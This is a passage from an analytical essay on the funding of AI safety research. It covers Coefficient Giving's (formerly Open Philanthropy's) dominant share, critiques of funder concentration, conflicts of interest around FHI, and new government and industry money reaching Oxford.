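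Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives GovAI as an example of field-building, which means finding capable people who want to work on a problem and helping them do so. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest*, written while Effective Ventures was still GovAI's legal host, states that Open Philanthropy had provided most of its funding up to then.

Outside the university, GovAI could use its money to hire staff much more easily. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its spending for the year at $11.9 million, almost double the 2024 figure. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak, though its budget also paid for a large fellowship programme and a new office in London. It had stayed in the city of Oxford for four years after leaving the university, and moved out in April 2025.

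## Does the field depend on too few funders?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is still by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. A public tally from mid-2026, compiled from funders' grant lists and announcements, roughly shows its lead over other funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
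| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Six smaller funders | about $29m | about $50m |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI.

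On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make the market just as concentrated. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of about 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and will have between 2.6 and 2.7 in 2026.

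Most of that improvement depends on two guesses. The Longview forecast is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation forecast is an estimate based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. If both give half as much as forecast, Coefficient Giving's share will be 68%, not much lower than in 2025.

The tally leaves out unpublished grants, governments and the safety teams inside AI companies, and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building. The funder committed another $352 million in August 2026. Some of the committed money will take years to spend. More than $70 million for the research lab Redwood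 Research covers two years, and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three.

A funder's share of the whole field's funding matters less to any one organisation than whether that organisation could replace its main funder. GovAI got most of its early money from Open Philanthropy and would have had trouble finding a replacement.

### Who decides what to study?

A funder as large as Coefficient Giving can set a field's agenda without giving anyone orders, because researchers know which proposals it is likely to fund. One adviser to wealthy donors recalled strategy meetings at which charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He sells advice on giving elsewhere, so he has a financial interest in criticizing the funder.

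The best evidence is Coefficient Giving's admission, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), that it was slow to act when advances in AI made technical safety research more valuable. The grantmaker was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small fund with several donors, was already paying for some of that work. But that fund had raised only about $30 million in three years, far too little to make up for a mistake by the main funder.

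A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the one who investigates it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It moves quickly because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years. It also encourages grantees to propose bigger plans and helps to create organisations it thinks are missing, so its staff shape the field with their own ideas as well as by choosing among other people's.

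Relying on a few funders can steer research, but FHI's history suggests that ordinary grants do too. The Amlin contract took FHI's researchers further from their interests than Open Philanthropy ever did. A researcher who wanted to work on AI risk probably had more freedom with Open Philanthropy's money than with a research council's.

That is a good defence of the funder but a weaker defence of relying on so few funders. Open Philanthropy didn't need to redirect FHI, because it had chosen a group whose values closely matched those of effective altruism. Researchers who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about what mattered would have found its money much harder to get. If there had been several large funders, they could have applied to another.

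### Does dependence silence criticism?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on what they called the techno-utopian approach. Both worked in the field they were criticising, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at its Cambridge partner, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The approach combines three beliefs: that there is value in humans becoming something more than human, that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people alive now. Cremer and Kemp thought very few people held all three. They pointed out that Bostrom's original definition of existential risk included a future in which humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but made no major technological progress. They also objected that the field got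 a disproportionate share of its money from millionaires and billionaires, who often also held advisory posts in it.

Cremer wrote in an online post that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had picked because they expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers argued with the paper on its merits and supported the pair. Others accused them of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer said senior scholars had warned in private that the two could lose any chance of funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised the movement's central figures. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments about, among other things, whether funders would turn against their institutions.

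Cremer wrote that they did not know whether these fears were justified. Her account is good evidence that people had them, and even unfounded fears can keep a researcher quiet. It is much weaker evidence about the funders, since she names no one whom Open Philanthropy punished. Outsiders also can't check what the unnamed scholars said, or how much their objections came from a low opinion of the paper. The paper came out, but people who dropped similar projects would have left no record.

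Later events leave the matter unsettled. Someone with access to grant money replied to the post and offered to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Open Philanthropy lists no award to FHI after November 2021, just before the paper appeared, but the faculty's freeze and the departures from FHI are enough to explain that.

A single dominant funder creates a problem even if it is fair. It has to turn down work it thinks is poor, and it can easily mistake work it disagrees with for poor work. A rejected critic can't tell whether the proposal was poor or the funder just disagreed with it. If five funders with different views all reject the proposal, poor quality becomes a more likely explanation.

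### Would a more democratic system work better?

Cremer and Kemp mostly wanted to change how the field does research and gives advice. They asked researchers to separate the science of extinction from its ethics, state their moral assumptions, and borrow better methods from fields such as disaster planning. They also wanted a wider range of people in the field, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on its policy recommendations. They relied partly on models in which a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a less diverse group of individually better problem-solvers.

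Cremer's post went further on money. She called for breaking up the big funding bodies, making each organisation less reliant on technology billionaires, and giving people lower down some control over how funders distribute grants.

The main objection, which even one of the paper's defenders made, is that consensus or voting would rule out risky projects. Some philanthropists deliberately back projects that will probably fail, because one big success can make up for the rest. A committee that needs broad agreement tends to drop such projects, and it would also struggle to find neglected causes, because few people care about them yet. Another critic expected a citizens' assembly to cut spending on AI and engineered pandemics. Someone replied that this assumed the current spending was right, which was the point in dispute.

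The objection about risky bets is convincing for grants. FHI began with no track record and didn't belong to an established discipline, and it is hard to imagine a representative assembly choosing it in 2005. But the objection doesn't count against asking citizens about policy. An assembly could reject a proposal for worldwide surveillance, one of Cremer and Kemp's examples of where the field's ideas might lead, without having a say over who gets a research post.

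### What happens when a donor changes its mind

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one field. It kept all its main programmes. It said that working on so many subjects had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the work. It also said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

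Open Philanthropy's researchers had wanted to explore whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures wouldn't pay for it. A large professional staff therefore did little to protect the affected groups.

The clearest loss was at Rethink Priorities, a research charity. According to a contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, an online discussion, Good Ventures' money for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of the charity's work for the previous 18 months. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the charity's insect research through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

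Participants in the same discussion also debated whether Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything associated with the American right. One cited its 2021 support for a centre at the American Conservative Union as a counterexample. The suspicion was at least partly justified, because Coefficient Giving later named some conservative groups working on AI policy as examples of grantees that might not suit Good Ventures.

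By October 2025 Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again, and to considering more right-of-centre AI policy. A wealthy foundation can easily reverse a decision after a year or so, but by then a small research group may have lost its staff.

FHI's main donor was still willing to fund it when the faculty stopped it from hiring, so FHI did not end because it depended on too few funders. A second donor of the same size would not have prevented the hiring freeze.

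### The ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed

FHI's staff and funders knew each other well. When Open Philanthropy explained its contribution to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, it listed its staff's connections to the applicants. According to GiveWell, Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, had worked at FHI, was still a research associate there and had social ties with many of its staff. Five applicants had links to FHI. Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had two proposals in the round.

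Daniel Dewey, a friend and former colleague of Beckstead's, was heavily involved in running the round and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts for the grant. He was also a research fellow at FHI, which won the round's largest award. An expert panel chose the winners, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that Dewey influenced its choices. Even so, many academic funders would have kept an applicant's employee out of the process.

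The list also covered applicants other than FHI. One was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. The head of another, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and its former head had become a GiveWell analyst.

Beckstead's experience at FHI helped him when he investigated Open Philanthropy's first large grant to it two years later. An outsider might have missed the weaknesses in how Bostrom supervised junior staff, but Beckstead was also judging friends and a former boss.

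Disclosure lets readers allow for a funder's ties to FHI, but it doesn't give them a second opinion. In a field with several big funders, a grantmaker without such ties could have judged the same evidence independently. Disclosure also depends on the funder publishing something, and Open Philanthropy wrote little about its largest award to FHI. A typical grant now needs only two people to agree, so their personal ties matter more.

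### More donors, or more people deciding?

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, has itself been seeking other donors. In 2025 it argued that they could correct its blind spots, pay for things Good Ventures wouldn't, and give policy groups supporters who suited their politics or their country. It claimed it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. The estimate is its own and comes from an appeal for donors, but it is plausible for good projects that Good Ventures had ruled out for reasons other than cost-effectiveness.

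Many of its top grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any one source. If a group will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from elsewhere allows it to take another from Good Ventures. This makes outside donations more powerful, although one funder may still pay for nearly half of the group's work.

More donors also don't guarantee that more people will decide where the money goes. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes 2024 as the year the organisation began supporting other funders on a large scale. By late 2025 it was advising more than 20 donors on AI safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, predicts that dozens of philanthropists will try to give or invest tens of billions of dollars within several years, with only a tiny number of advisers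 to guide most of it. If those advisers work at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, the same few people will decide how to spend many more donors' money.

In 2026, the donor adviser who described those strategy meetings said he would rather have two Coefficient Givings than one twice as big. He wanted people who had become rich from AI companies to build rivals of similar size or enlarge medium-sized funds, and he didn't want to break up Coefficient Giving itself. He runs a medium-sized global health fund and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

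His proposal has a serious drawback, known as the unilateralist's curse. If any funder can act alone, a harmful project needs support from only the most optimistic one. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly backing a dangerous project. The chance that at least one backs it is 41% with five independent funders and 79% with 15. Having more funders also helps good projects. If each funder has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting one, five independent funders will all reject it only 3% of the time.

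Funders talk to each other and hire from the same small pool, so both effects would be weaker in practice. By this calculation, a handful of large funders is still better than dozens, at least for work that could do harm. The case for more funders is stronger for a philosophy group like FHI, where a bad grant mostly wastes money.

Open Philanthropy could have helped rival funders earlier. Oliver Habryka, who has helped run grant rounds with Tallinn's money, complained in 2024 that it had refused to fund his efforts to bring in other donors and had discouraged those efforts. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if this had happened and that he wanted more funders too. Habryka's new fund, Lightcone Commons, started in 2026 with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

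### Does the new money help Oxford?

Oxford's largest new source of AI money in 2026 is the British government. In June UKRI, the state research funder, announced £60 million for two AI labs, one led by Oxford and the other by University College London. An equal split would give Oxford's lab £30 million, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy ever committed to FHI, though both labs have partners at other universities.

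UKRI meant the money for open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware and for AI that can learn without vast central computing power, not for work on AI risk. *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper* (Young, 2026) describes the benefit as AI that more businesses and public services can afford. The University of Oxford launched its lab, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), as a national programme to transform how AI is developed.

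In October, the chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million in computing, or $50 million a year for five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) names BOLD, UCL's lab and Imperial College London among the beneficiaries.

Oxford's share of Nvidia's computing is unknown. Radar Digital reported in *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) that Nvidia had not explained how it would divide the computing. Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that Imperial didn't say which of its projects would benefit.

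The pledge is also for computing capacity rather than grant payments, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) points out. Computing capacity helps a lab that trains and tests AI agents, because such experiments can be expensive. It won't pay researchers' salaries, which were most of what FHI needed, and a philosopher or policy specialist could do little with it.

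Other AI companies are supporting research in the same way. When the government put £100 million into a new lab for AI and biosecurity that month, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed up to £200 million in credits and access to their models (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Researchers need that access to study the most capable systems, but it makes them dependent on the companies whose products they are testing. A company could decline to renew access after an embarrassing result. The OpenAI Foundation has a related problem, because much of its wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

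The conflict is mild when a company's interests match the public's. Nvidia's customers want AI agents that follow instructions, so Nvidia has good reason to support research that makes agents more reliable. Its interests differ from the public's when researchers ask whether governments should limit the supply of advanced chips or require controls inside them. Coefficient Giving has paid think tanks to study such controls, work that a chipmaker is unlikely to fund. At Oxford, the problem would be worse for the AI Governance Initiative than for BOLD, because the Initiative's 2025 grant pays for technical work on governing AI.
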